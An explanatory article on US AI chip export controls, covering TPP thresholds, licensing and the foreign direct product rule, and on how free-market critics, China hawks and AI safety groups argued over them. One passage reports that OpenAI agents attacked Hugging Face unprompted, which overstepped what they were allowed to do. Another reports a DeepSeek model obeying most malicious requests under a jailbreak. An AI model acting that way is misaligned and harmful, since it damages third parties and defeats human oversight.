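# Market-oriented and safety-oriented support for US AI chip export controls, and where it split

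## What do US chip export controls restrict, and who argues over them?

The United States requires a licence to sell its most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, along with much of the equipment used to make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes these export controls and decides licence applications. It imposed the first China-wide limits on AI chips in October 2022, tightened them in October 2023 and widened them in December 2024. From 2025 the second Trump administration tightened some controls and relaxed others, most visibly by letting Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell products to China that BIS had previously blocked.

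The controls drew support both from free-market conservatives who regard the Chinese government as an adversary and from groups whose main worry is that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Other free-market advocates thought the controls would make American firms lose customers and push China to build its own chips. Much of the dispute is technical and concerns which chips to restrict, by what measure, and under which licensing policy.

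### Training, inference and memory

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of multiplications and additions at the same time. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images and later found that they suited neural networks, because running a neural network mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers.

Developers use the chips for training and inference. In training, they repeatedly run text, images or other data through a model and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. Training a leading model occupies thousands of linked chips for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. The first round of controls covered chips used for both, according to *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*,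 an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

A chip's usefulness depends on how fast it reads memory as well as how fast it does arithmetic. A typical language model writes its answer one word-fragment at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights again for each fragment. If the weights take up 70 gigabytes and the chip reads 3.5 terabytes from its memory each second, one pass takes a fiftieth of a second, so a single user gets at most 50 fragments a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. Operators can produce more fragments in total by serving many users in one pass, but the chip must also read each conversation's own working data.

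AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) justified limits on HBM by the memory capacity and bandwidth it provides for advanced AI models. A chip with modest computing speed but fast memory can be good for inference even if it is poor for training. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, was such a chip.

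### Applying for a licence

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled products, each with a code. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. If a product's code and destination together require a licence, the exporter must apply to BIS, as must any company that wants to re-export the product from a third country. Applicants for AI chip licences must state the combined computing power of each item, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a trade-compliance site. After consulting the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, BIS can approve the sale, with or without conditions, announce that it intends to deny it, or return the application without action. It can also notify a single company by letter that a sale now needs a licence, without first publishing a rule.

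Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a licence unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to grant it. In case-by-case review, they weigh the facts with no default answer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that began the present controls, applied the presumption of denial to most licences for China. It made an exception for chipmaking goods going to factories in China whose owners were headquartered in the United States or in certain friendly countries. Officials would review those applications case by case, considering the level of technology, the customers and the compliance plans.

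Regulators can still approve a licence application under a presumption of denial, or reject one under case-by-case review. But a government can open or close a market by switching between the two policies, without changing the list of controlled chips. The Trump administration made this kind of change for Nvidia's H200 when it replaced the presumption of denial with conditional licences, according to the trade publication PYMNTS.

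Outsiders see little of the licensing process. BIS expected the 2022 chip controls to bring in about 1,600 extra licence applications a year. When a commenter asked it to publish figures on pending, refused and conditional licences, BIS replied that the law requires it to withhold some categories of licensing information unless releasing it serves the national interest. So people often argue about how strictly BIS enforces its own policy without the data that would settle the question.

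### How BIS measures a chip

The main test is a number called total processing performance (TPP). The formula comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. Manufacturers by convention count each of these as two operations on their datasheets, which is why the formula includes a 2. In practice, one multiplies the datasheet speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each input. If the chip has several processing units, one adds their values together.

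Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of roughly 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 at which the strictest controls begin. At 8 bits, the H100 does about twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so the TPP is nearly the same. When the results differ, BIS uses the highest. It ignores the larger "sparse" figures on some datasheets, which assume that the chip can skip zeros.

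If BIS limited only TPP, buyers could get around the limit by buying many smaller chips that each fall below it. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's advanced circuitry. The October 2023 thresholds combine the two.

| Control paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
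| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

A data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,800 and 300 square millimetres of silicon has a density of 6.0, which puts it under the strictest paragraph. If the same chip used 600 square millimetres, its density would be 3.0 and it would fall outside the table. It would also cost more to produce, making a large cluster of such chips expensive. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are restricted only if their TPP reaches 4,800, a concession that mostly benefits gaming cards.

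Neither measure includes memory bandwidth. A designer can get a chip under the thresholds by reducing its arithmetic speed and leaving its memory unchanged, and the chip can still run trained models well.

### Reaching factories outside the United States

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes most of them. BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule because a control on goods leaving American ports would miss these chips. The rule brings a foreign-made item under US law if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software. It also covers an item if the plant that made it, or a major piece of that plant's equipment, is a product of American technology. Since chip factories everywhere use American design software and machine tools, the rule covers almost all advanced chips.

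Whether an item needs a licence depends on more than its origin. It must also match a controlled description and be bound for a specified destination, user or use, and the seller must know this or have reason to know it. This knowledge requirement is a weak point. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a report for members of Congress, notes that it limits firms' liability for what happens to their exports.

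BIS used this method against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2020. It extended the method to advanced chips bound for anywhere in China in 2022, and to more chipmaking machinery in 2024. By then officials were willing to assume that any integrated circuit in the world had been made with at least one American tool. For sales to certain blacklisted Chinese chipmakers, a foreign-made machine containing even one chip now counts as a warning flag for the seller.

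### From October 2022 to December 2024

Before 2022, US export controls mostly targeted particular buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept an Entity List of foreign organisations that could receive American goods only under licence, and the first Trump administration added Huawei and others. But a listing applied only to the named organisation and its named subsidiaries. According to the Congressional Research Service, Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, BIS did not list Honor, and Honor resumed dealing with American suppliers.

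The October 2022 rule closed that gap by controlling exports of advanced chips to all of China. Officials reasoned that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian research and the armed forces, made it hard for sellers to tell civilian customers from military ones. They also restricted chipmaking equipment and barred Americans from helping to produce advanced chips in China without a licence, since a ban on finished chips would achieve little if China could make its own. A separate control covered supercomputers, defined as systems with at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit computing power in a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. This included machines assembled from ordinary parts.

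The 2022 test covered a chip only if it had both high computing power and a fast connection to other chips. Nvidia found a way around this within weeks. It reduced the connection speed of its A100 and H100 from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The sales were legal because the chips complied with the limits as BIS had written them. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

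In October 2023 BIS replaced its connection speed test with one for performance density, the National Law Review reported. BIS said chips below the old limits "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", according to Export Compliance Daily. It also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries through which chips might reach China, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Applications for most of these countries had a presumption of approval, unless the buyer or its parent company was headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Nvidia responded with another chip, the H20.

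By December 2024, concern had shifted to what China could build for itself. Chinese factories were still buying foreign-made tools that depended on American technology, and China's chip designers needed HBM for their own AI processors. BIS put controls on HBM and extended the foreign direct product rule to those tools. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists controls on 24 types of manufacturing equipment and three types of software tool, along with 140 additions to the Entity List. Changxin Memory Technologies, which leads China's effort to make HBM, was still not on that list in September 2025.

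In 2022, the official reasons for the controls concerned the Chinese state's nuclear and missile design, military planning and surveillance. The December 2024 rule repeated these reasons and added that advanced AI could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyberattacks. These added risks do not depend on China, and AI safety groups had been warning about them for years. A month later, BIS issued the broader AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Trump administration dropped in May 2025.

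### The camps

A market-oriented group generally favours light regulation and private markets, whatever its view of trade with China. A China hawk treats the Chinese government as a strategic adversary and accepts economic costs to weaken its military or technology. A safety-oriented group works on AI mainly to prevent severe harm from advanced systems. An organisation can be both market-oriented and hawkish, but those two commitments conflict over chip controls.

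The Heritage Foundation and the Hudson Institute, two conservative think tanks in Washington, both defend private enterprise at home and regard Beijing as the main foreign threat. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) is just as hawkish, but it focuses mainly on national security and says less about regulation in general. *Secure Line Readout* (2026), a bulletin from its lobbying arm, FDD Action, quotes FDD fellow Craig Singleton summarizing the hawks' case: "In the AI race, compute is power." On this view, chips are strategic assets, and ordinary arguments for free trade do not apply to them.

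The market-oriented critics include the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that distrusts most trade restrictions, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which wants a hard line on Chinese industrial policy but warns that broad chip controls reduce American firms' revenue. Many critics also make the market-access argument, that selling US chips to China keeps Chinese firms dependent on them and pays for American research. Nvidia, which has an obvious commercial interest, makes it too. The underlying complaint dates from the start of the controls, when a member of Congress, commenting on the 2022 rule, passed on a constituent's fear that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would fill any gap American firms left. BIS replied that it shared the concern about unilateral controls and would keep them as narrow as it could.

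The safety-oriented groups include the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington. They are interested in chips because training a dangerous model takes a great many of them, and because chips are far easier to count than software or ideas. Their arguments seldom start with China.

Some of the most active participants don't fit neatly into any of these descriptions. The Institute for Progress campaigns for faster innovation and fewer obstacles to building things, which sounds market-oriented, but some of its staff work on AI security and argue for chip controls. The Center for a New American Security is a bipartisan defence think tank whose researchers write about both the Chinese military and the hazards of AI. Each organization should be classified by its actual positions rather than put under one heading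 in advance.

Fellows do not always speak for their organisations, either. Heritage has long expected its staff to speak with one voice, but the Center for a New American Security, the American Enterprise Institute and the Council on Foreign Relations take no institutional positions on policy, and colleagues there may disagree in public. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council, told a House subcommittee that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment are among the most powerful tools the United States has in its technological competition with China. His testimony, which the Council published as *Protecting the Foundation*, is good evidence of his own view but not of a Council position.

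## Why did China hawks and AI safety groups want the same controls?

China hawks wanted to keep the United States ahead of China. Safety-oriented groups saw chips as one of the few parts of AI development that a government can control, and many of them also feared the Chinese government. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an op-ed in favour of stronger chip controls with Matt Pottinger, a China hawk who had been deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration. That July, people from both camps signed a letter opposing sales of the H20.

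Anthropic belongs partly to both camps, and its staff have written some of the most complete versions of both arguments. It also sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so it gains commercially if Chinese developers run short of chips.

### The national-security argument

China has skilled AI engineers, plenty of data and cheap electricity, but not enough advanced chips. Hawks focus on chips because Washington has more influence over China's supply of them than over the other three. Tarun Chhabra (2025) of Anthropic told a Senate committee that chips and the tools for making them were the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap in AI. Jack Clark (2025), an Anthropic co-founder, told a House committee that the controls had already limited China's ability to produce advanced chips at scale.

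Chinese developers describe the same shortage. Written answers to a House committee, published by US Congress (2025), cite DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's admission that chips were holding Chinese AI back. According to those answers, Chinese labs needed up to four times more computing power to match American results. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites a projection that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

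DeepSeek's cheaply trained models seemed to weaken this argument in January 2025 by suggesting that clever engineering could replace chips. Amodei responded in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that when training becomes more efficient, companies spend as much as before or more to train a better model, because a smarter model is worth so much to them. In his hypothetical example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%. A technique that doubles efficiency cuts the cost of the 40% model to $5 million, but whoever has more chips can still train a better model. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. He thought smugglers might get tens of thousands of chips into China, but doubted that anyone could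 hide a trade worth $10 billion or more.

Hawks then argue that the Chinese military will use civilian AI. BIS had reasoned this way in 2022, when it cited military-civil fusion. By 2026, hawks could also cite Anthropic's report that the Chinese military was buying commercial models and using DeepSeek's to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. Software also spreads faster than hardware, so if a government's model became better at targeting or at finding software flaws, the government could deploy it within weeks. The same models could speed up research on semiconductors, biotechnology and new materials, so the military argument leads to an economic one.

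Amodei writes that if China gets millions of chips, both it and the United States will have very powerful AI, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. If China doesn't get them, only the United States and its allies will have such systems, at least for a while. Since AI can help build better AI, that temporary lead might become a lasting one.

The procurement evidence shows that civilian models reach the Chinese military, but it is much weaker evidence of how far a slightly better model would change a war. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but asks why a small advantage in models should outweigh manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. The blogger Scott Alexander, who takes the dangers of AI seriously, had raised a related doubt in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies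 Aren't Races*, arguing that Thomas Edison may have won the electricity race, but the balance of power stayed the same. A lead of a year or two matters enormously if AI soon starts improving itself, and much less if AI turns out like electricity. Many safety advocates expect AI to start improving itself soon, which helps explain why the hawks' argument appeals to them.

### Free trade with an exception

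Free traders hold that a voluntary sale leaves buyer and seller better off, but it can still harm others. Hawks argue that when Nvidia sells chips to China, Nvidia and its customer gain while everyone else bears the military risk. Adam Smith allowed for this kind of exception to free trade in *The Wealth of Nations*. He defended laws favouring English shipping because he thought defence mattered more than wealth. A market-oriented hawk can therefore oppose chip exports and still want open trade in nearly everything else.

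Michael McFaul, a former US ambassador to Russia and not a free-market campaigner, recommends something similar in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*. He would keep trade and investment going while limiting China's access to technology that threatens US security. He puts the cost of a sharp economic break at more than $1 trillion in lost American sales over ten years. He also argues that cutting more ties would make China less dependent on the world economy, so it would have less to lose by invading Taiwan.

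Unlike most exports, chips are also in short supply. In late 2025 Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that every advanced chip sold to China is one that an American company can't use. He compared the sales to giving the Soviet Union American rockets during the space race. He answered the market-access argument by doubting that Beijing would behave like an ordinary customer, since it could buy Nvidia's chips and keep buying Chinese ones at any price.

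The Institute for Progress (IFP) campaigns for faster innovation but also supports controls. Its 2026 report on automated AI research sets criteria for new policies, including that they target only serious and irreversible harms and have few downsides if the feared risks never appear. The report recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking tools, along with more electricity and data centres at home. IFP co-founder Alec Stapp has said that the reason to win the AI race is to make sure free societies can defend themselves. In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Panickssery quotes and disputes this remark, arguing that China isn't going to invade and topple the United States.

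People who wanted light regulation at home disagreed about export controls. Alexander's essay quotes David Cowan, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, calling Nvidia "a national security risk". David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, opposed AI safety regulation and also worked to loosen export controls.

### Why safety groups care about chips

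*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the most systematic case for using chips to govern AI. Its 19 authors, from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, asked which ingredients of AI a government could realistically control, and rated each on four properties. One was whether anyone can deny others access to it, and they found that much easier to do with chips than with data, algorithms or trained models. The table gives their ratings on the other three properties.

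| | Computing power | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders detect it? | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Can anyone measure it? | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Do few suppliers provide it? | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Chips are physical objects, so they are easier to control than data and algorithms, which people can copy at almost no cost. The data centres that train leading models are hard to hide because they use a great deal of power. The chip supply chain also depends on very few companies. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs.

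Sastry and colleagues thought that policing how people use AI after the fact, as governments do with most products, would fail against the worst risks. Running a copy of a finished model takes far less hardware than training it, and thieves can steal the weights. One copy may be enough to do great harm if someone uses it to design a pathogen and then shares the design. So they wanted governments to be able to step in before a dangerous model exists. They also listed weaknesses in chip controls. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs, some narrow but dangerous models need few chips, and a country facing controls may build a separate supply chain.

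This argument would justify rules for American developers equally well, and those who made it disagreed about which policies were desirable. Safety advocates who want to deny chips to China in particular need a further reason, usually that a lead over China allows more time for testing and regulation. Anthropic, which wants a lead of 12 to 24 months, argues that in a close race companies release models before testing them properly and governments avoid making rules for fear of falling behind. It also considers Chinese developers less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results. When US government testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

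These figures concern misuse and provide little evidence about whether a developer can keep control of its own systems. American companies have had trouble doing so. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. Amodei also acknowledges milder incidents at Anthropic.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimated how much safety rules would reduce the American lead over China. He thought the United States had about 10 times China's computing power, which gave it a lead of one or two years. By his estimate, proposed safety rules would add 1 or 2% to training costs and reduce that advantage to about 9.8 times. Drawing on projections by the Institute for Progress, he put the American advantage in newly added computing power at 31 times without smuggling and 10 times with it. Large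 legal sales to China could reduce it to about 2 times. If he was roughly right, chip policy mattered far more to the race than any safety law under discussion.

The time gained may be shorter than expected from the chip numbers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about 6 or 7 months behind, and that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. They learn from published research and train their models on the output of American ones, a practice called distillation, and chip controls don't prevent either.

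Safety groups also hope chips could one day help governments check compliance with an international agreement. Arms-control treaties often depend on each side being able to verify the other's actions. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international chip registry, satellite monitoring of data centres, and hardware that would block a risky training run until several parties consented. Alexander notes that a device reporting a chip's location would help monitor a pause and catch smugglers.

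Monitoring through the supply chain works best when everybody buys from the same few companies. If controls push China onto its own chips, Washington and its allies will have less say over how those chips are built and know less about where they are. That is a problem for safety advocates hoping for a verified agreement, but not for hawks, as long as the Chinese chips are worse.

### What each side wants the lead for

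China hawks treat the US lead in AI as the goal. It deters Beijing and supports American industry, and they see no natural point at which to give it up. Safety advocates value the lead because developers can use some of it to test more or go more slowly.

The two groups' concerns overlap. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* quotes a July 2026 letter in which Amodei said his "primary concern" was that authoritarian governments might use AI to gain permanent military superiority or to repress their own people. He put that ahead of accidents and misuse. In his 2025 essay, he wrote that he wanted to deny China military dominance, but not the medical and scientific benefits of AI. Alexander likewise wrote that safety advocates do want to win, because anyone who expects superintelligence is reluctant to let dictators have it.

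Chip controls don't by themselves make American developers careful. American companies may buy the chips that China can't and use them to train new models sooner. The safety argument, unlike the hawks' argument, therefore needs a second policy that uses the US lead to make development at home slower or better tested.

### Would they trade chips for a slowdown?

Suppose Beijing offered a verified agreement to slow AI development, and asked for American chips in return.

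On the hawks' premises, the United States shouldn't give China chips in exchange for an agreement. The chips would strengthen the Chinese military and shrink the US lead, and Beijing would still have them if it later abandoned the agreement. A hawk might accept a deal that froze both countries in place with the United States ahead, but such a deal wouldn't include the chips.

Safety advocates have more reason to consider it, though few of their arguments clearly support it. Pause AI, a campaign group that wants to halt development of the most powerful systems, proposes an international treaty that China would sign, and thinks China should want one too. For such a group, the quality of verification would matter more than how many chips each side owned. But Pause AI bases its appeal to China on shared danger and doesn't propose compensating Beijing for joining.

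Alexander thinks that even a treaty without chip sales would favour China. In a footnote to the Astral Codex Ten essay, he says that the United States is mostly building AI while China is mostly learning to build chips. A ban on building AI would stop the American work but not the Chinese work, so China would be in a stronger position when the treaty ended. He suggests waiting five to ten years, restricting Chinese chip development as well, or compensating the United States in some other way. By that reasoning, Washington should ask for a concession, and selling chips to China would tilt the treaty further in China's favour.

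Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts but believes they go best when the United States is far ahead. The IFP report recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare for verification, while closing gaps in the chip controls. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which the same team wrote for Noahpinion, argues that a longer lead gives the United States more leverage in negotiations. That leverage is only useful if Washington eventually offers something in return, and access to chips is an obvious thing to offer, but none of the report's 23 recommendations is to relax the controls.

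### Objections from people who fear AI

Some people who share the safety camp's fears think the controls make things worse. *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, opposes the American attempt to win. It argues only from geopolitics, setting aside the dangers of misuse and uncontrolled AI. In it, Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. That is a fair question for anyone who believes that races make developers careless, because a government that expects to fall permanently behind has a strong reason to hurry.

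In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra replies that China already has talent and energy, and he thinks the race would be much tighter if it had the chips as well. The safety camp itself considers a tight race dangerous. Anthropic adds that Beijing began its big chip-building programmes years before the controls, so the controls can't have caused them. Alexander considers the worry that too large an American lead might frighten China into making chips its first priority. He finds this argument too clever, and adds that anyone who wants a small lead for that reason can't also object that safety rules would shrink it.

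These replies explain the past better than they predict what China will do next. Alexander believes Chinese leaders, with a few exceptions, don't expect superintelligence and have accepted being a year or two behind while they concentrate on robots, drones and factories. If so, the controls had not provoked an all-out sprint by late 2025. But that restraint depends on Beijing continuing to think a short delay is harmless, and American officials and executives keep saying in public that it would be decisive.

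Other critics object more to how China is described than to the controls. Lorenzo Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a reader's letter to the Straits Times, accepts that Amodei's case for controls may be sound. But he thinks it is unrealistic to call China a grave danger and then expect it to negotiate, and he would start from what both countries stand to lose. He cites a study that found that describing adversaries negatively makes the public less willing to cooperate with them, though he concedes that it did not cover political leaders.

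NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* mentions that the US and China held their first AI dialogue in 2024, when the chip controls of 2022 and 2023 were already in force. So controls don't rule out talks, but a dialogue is much less than a verified agreement to slow AI development.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In June 2026, Amodei explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why many safety advocates had backed export controls. Like transparency laws and data collection, he wrote, controls kept options open when little else seemed possible. He now called such measures insufficient. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools to "pace" automated AI development, meaning to slow it deliberately if necessary.

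Amodei's essay on pacing followed in September, calling for independent evaluators inside AI companies, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and eventually coordination with authoritarian governments. According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he also asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. NDTV reports that he wanted the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible". Slowing down would use up some of that lead, so his plan gave him more reason to want chip controls.

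The ChinaTalk analysis goes further and suggests that the United States could regulate AI on its own without losing its lead. If American companies waited longer to release their models, Chinese developers would have less new American work to copy. Because each advance takes many times more computing power than the last, American companies could also give up a large share of theirs and lose less ground than one might expect, particularly while China is short of chips. If that holds, safety advocates depend less on Beijing's agreement and more on the controls. The analysis acknowledges that every version has trade-offs and that nobody knows what pacing would look like in practice.

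Donald Trump rejected Anthropic's proposed AI slowdown, though he agreed with Amodei that China must not catch up. His administration was also open to selling China the H200 chip, which Amodei opposed. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump on the slowdown. A hawk could accept Amodei's demands on chips and reject the rest of the plan.

Beijing's answer was hostile. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accusing Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI with "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Falcucci's argument would predict this reaction. But China had objected to the chip controls for years, and its response doesn't show that it would have welcomed a slowdown proposed without them.

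## Why did other market-oriented groups oppose the controls, and does the evidence support them?

Some opponents of the chip controls are as wary of Beijing as the hawks are. *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 2* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), is about slowing China's advance in industries such as semiconductors and machine tools. David Sacks has said that the United States won't remain the world's leading country if it loses the AI race. Woodhouse, in *The AI Race With China Is a Lie*, finds this hard to reconcile with Sacks's view that Nvidia should be free to sell Chinese companies all but its newest generation of chips.

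Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also wants to sell chips to China, but he told CNN in 2025 that he didn't think it mattered who "gets there first". So opponents of the controls disagree with each other about China.

### The case for selling

In *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, ITIF's president, Daniel Castro (2026), makes the market-access argument in full. He writes that Chinese AI companies overwhelmingly used American technology five years earlier. In his account, the controls made them doubt that they could keep buying it, and no company can build a billion-dollar business on chips that the next regulation might take away. They turned to Huawei, which spent more on research, raised production and made better chips. Meanwhile, American companies lost revenue and influence in one of the world's largest technology markets.

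The argument against the controls combines four claims: chip sales keep Chinese developers on American software, the revenue funds American research, bans speed up Huawei's chip development, and controls haven't held Chinese AI back. These claims can be accepted or rejected separately, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

Nvidia would profit directly if the argument prevailed. A note with Castro's article lists corporations, charitable foundations and individuals among ITIF's supporters but doesn't name them, so readers can't tell from it whether chip companies help fund the work. ITIF has at least been consistent. Its *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025) made much the same complaint about earlier restrictions, and in November 2026 Castro (2026), in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, still wanted targeted enforcement instead of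 broad new limits.

Other market-oriented critics rely less on the idea of Chinese dependence. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, accepts that limiting adversaries' computing power has become a security priority. But its *Beyond Chips* lists reasons to doubt that controls will keep working, including smuggling, uneven enforcement by allies and the costs to American firms. This is close to the usual free-market objection that trade restrictions are certain to cost domestic companies money but have an uncertain effect on the other country.

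### Would Chinese developers stay on Nvidia's software?

Developers usually program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, the company's software platform. Moving finished code to another company's chips takes time and money, so customers who start with Nvidia have a reason to stay. Nvidia gives away tools and training to attract developers, and Prospect's *Jensen Huang* reports that 1.5 million have signed up in China. Huawei claimed 5,270 monthly active developers for its AI chips in September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China’s Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because people who sign up may never use the platform, but the gap is enormous.

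Sceptics doubt that selling chips to China gives Washington much leverage over it. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2025), point out that a chip is a one-off purchase, unlike electricity, which a utility can cut off. Chinese developers could run their own software on American chips, then move to Chinese hardware when it was ready. American AI labs, including Anthropic, have already reduced their reliance on Nvidia's software. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) argues that the White House's hope of winning software loyalty through hardware sales comes from the contest over 5G phone networks, and that AI doesn't work that way.

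Chinese companies have started to switch away from Nvidia, more quickly for inference than for training. In late 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to run one of its models on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Global Times' *Media hype over Chinese firms*, a state newspaper's defence of the Chinese chip industry. DeepSeek also plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. But The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* says these chips are for running models, and that leading Chinese labs still rely on Nvidia for training. CUDA probably keeps some customers with Nvidia, but less firmly than the market-access argument requires.

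### Beijing's orders to buy Chinese

Nvidia can't keep Chinese customers dependent on its chips if their government won't let them buy. In November 2025, according to Castro, Chinese authorities reportedly told state-funded data centres to use domestic AI chips. In January 2026 they discouraged companies from buying the H200, which Washington had just approved for sale. By December, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, Beijing had in effect blocked H200 imports. Traders had reportedly stockpiled many in Hong Kong, and Beijing could let some through if the shortage got worse.

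Chinese AI developers still want the chips. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for permission to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. BIS returned the applications without a decision. Castro explains the contradiction by distinguishing Beijing's long-term industrial plans from the developers' immediate commercial interests.

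That explanation helps his case in one way, because if Chinese firms prefer Nvidia, open sales would take business from Huawei. But Washington can lift only its own restrictions, not Beijing's. In September 2025 Huang said he took Chinese leaders at their word when they spoke of wanting an "open market". The Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China’s AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* attacked this remark as naive. Beijing's first reported order to state-funded data centres came about two months after he made it.

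In *US-China: You Can't Addict Someone Who Has Their Own Lab*, Derek Scissors (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) rejects the dependence argument altogether. He says Huang and others fail to grasp Xi Jinping's intention to make China less dependent on the world, and ignore how far Xi has already succeeded. Other defenders of the controls also reject Huang's conclusion, but they put more weight on how badly Chinese chipmaking is doing. Scissors's reasoning is closer to Castro's description of China than to theirs.

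Chinese diplomats have also shown less interest in getting the controls lifted. Xi raised them regularly with Joe Biden, but they barely appeared in either government's account of his September 2026 visit to Washington. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who attributes this to Beijing's growing confidence in its own chips. The US can't easily use chip sales as political leverage over a government that has stopped asking for them. Castro would reply that the controls caused this change. If he is right, the argument for selling was better in 2022 than in 2026, and repealing the controls wouldn't bring the old market back.

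### Does Chinese revenue pay for American research?

Nvidia loses revenue when it can't sell to China, and it can't spend that revenue on research. Castro adds that each Chinese customer who leaves helps to finance a competitor. He doesn't estimate how much American research the lost sales would have funded, so the claim is difficult to test.

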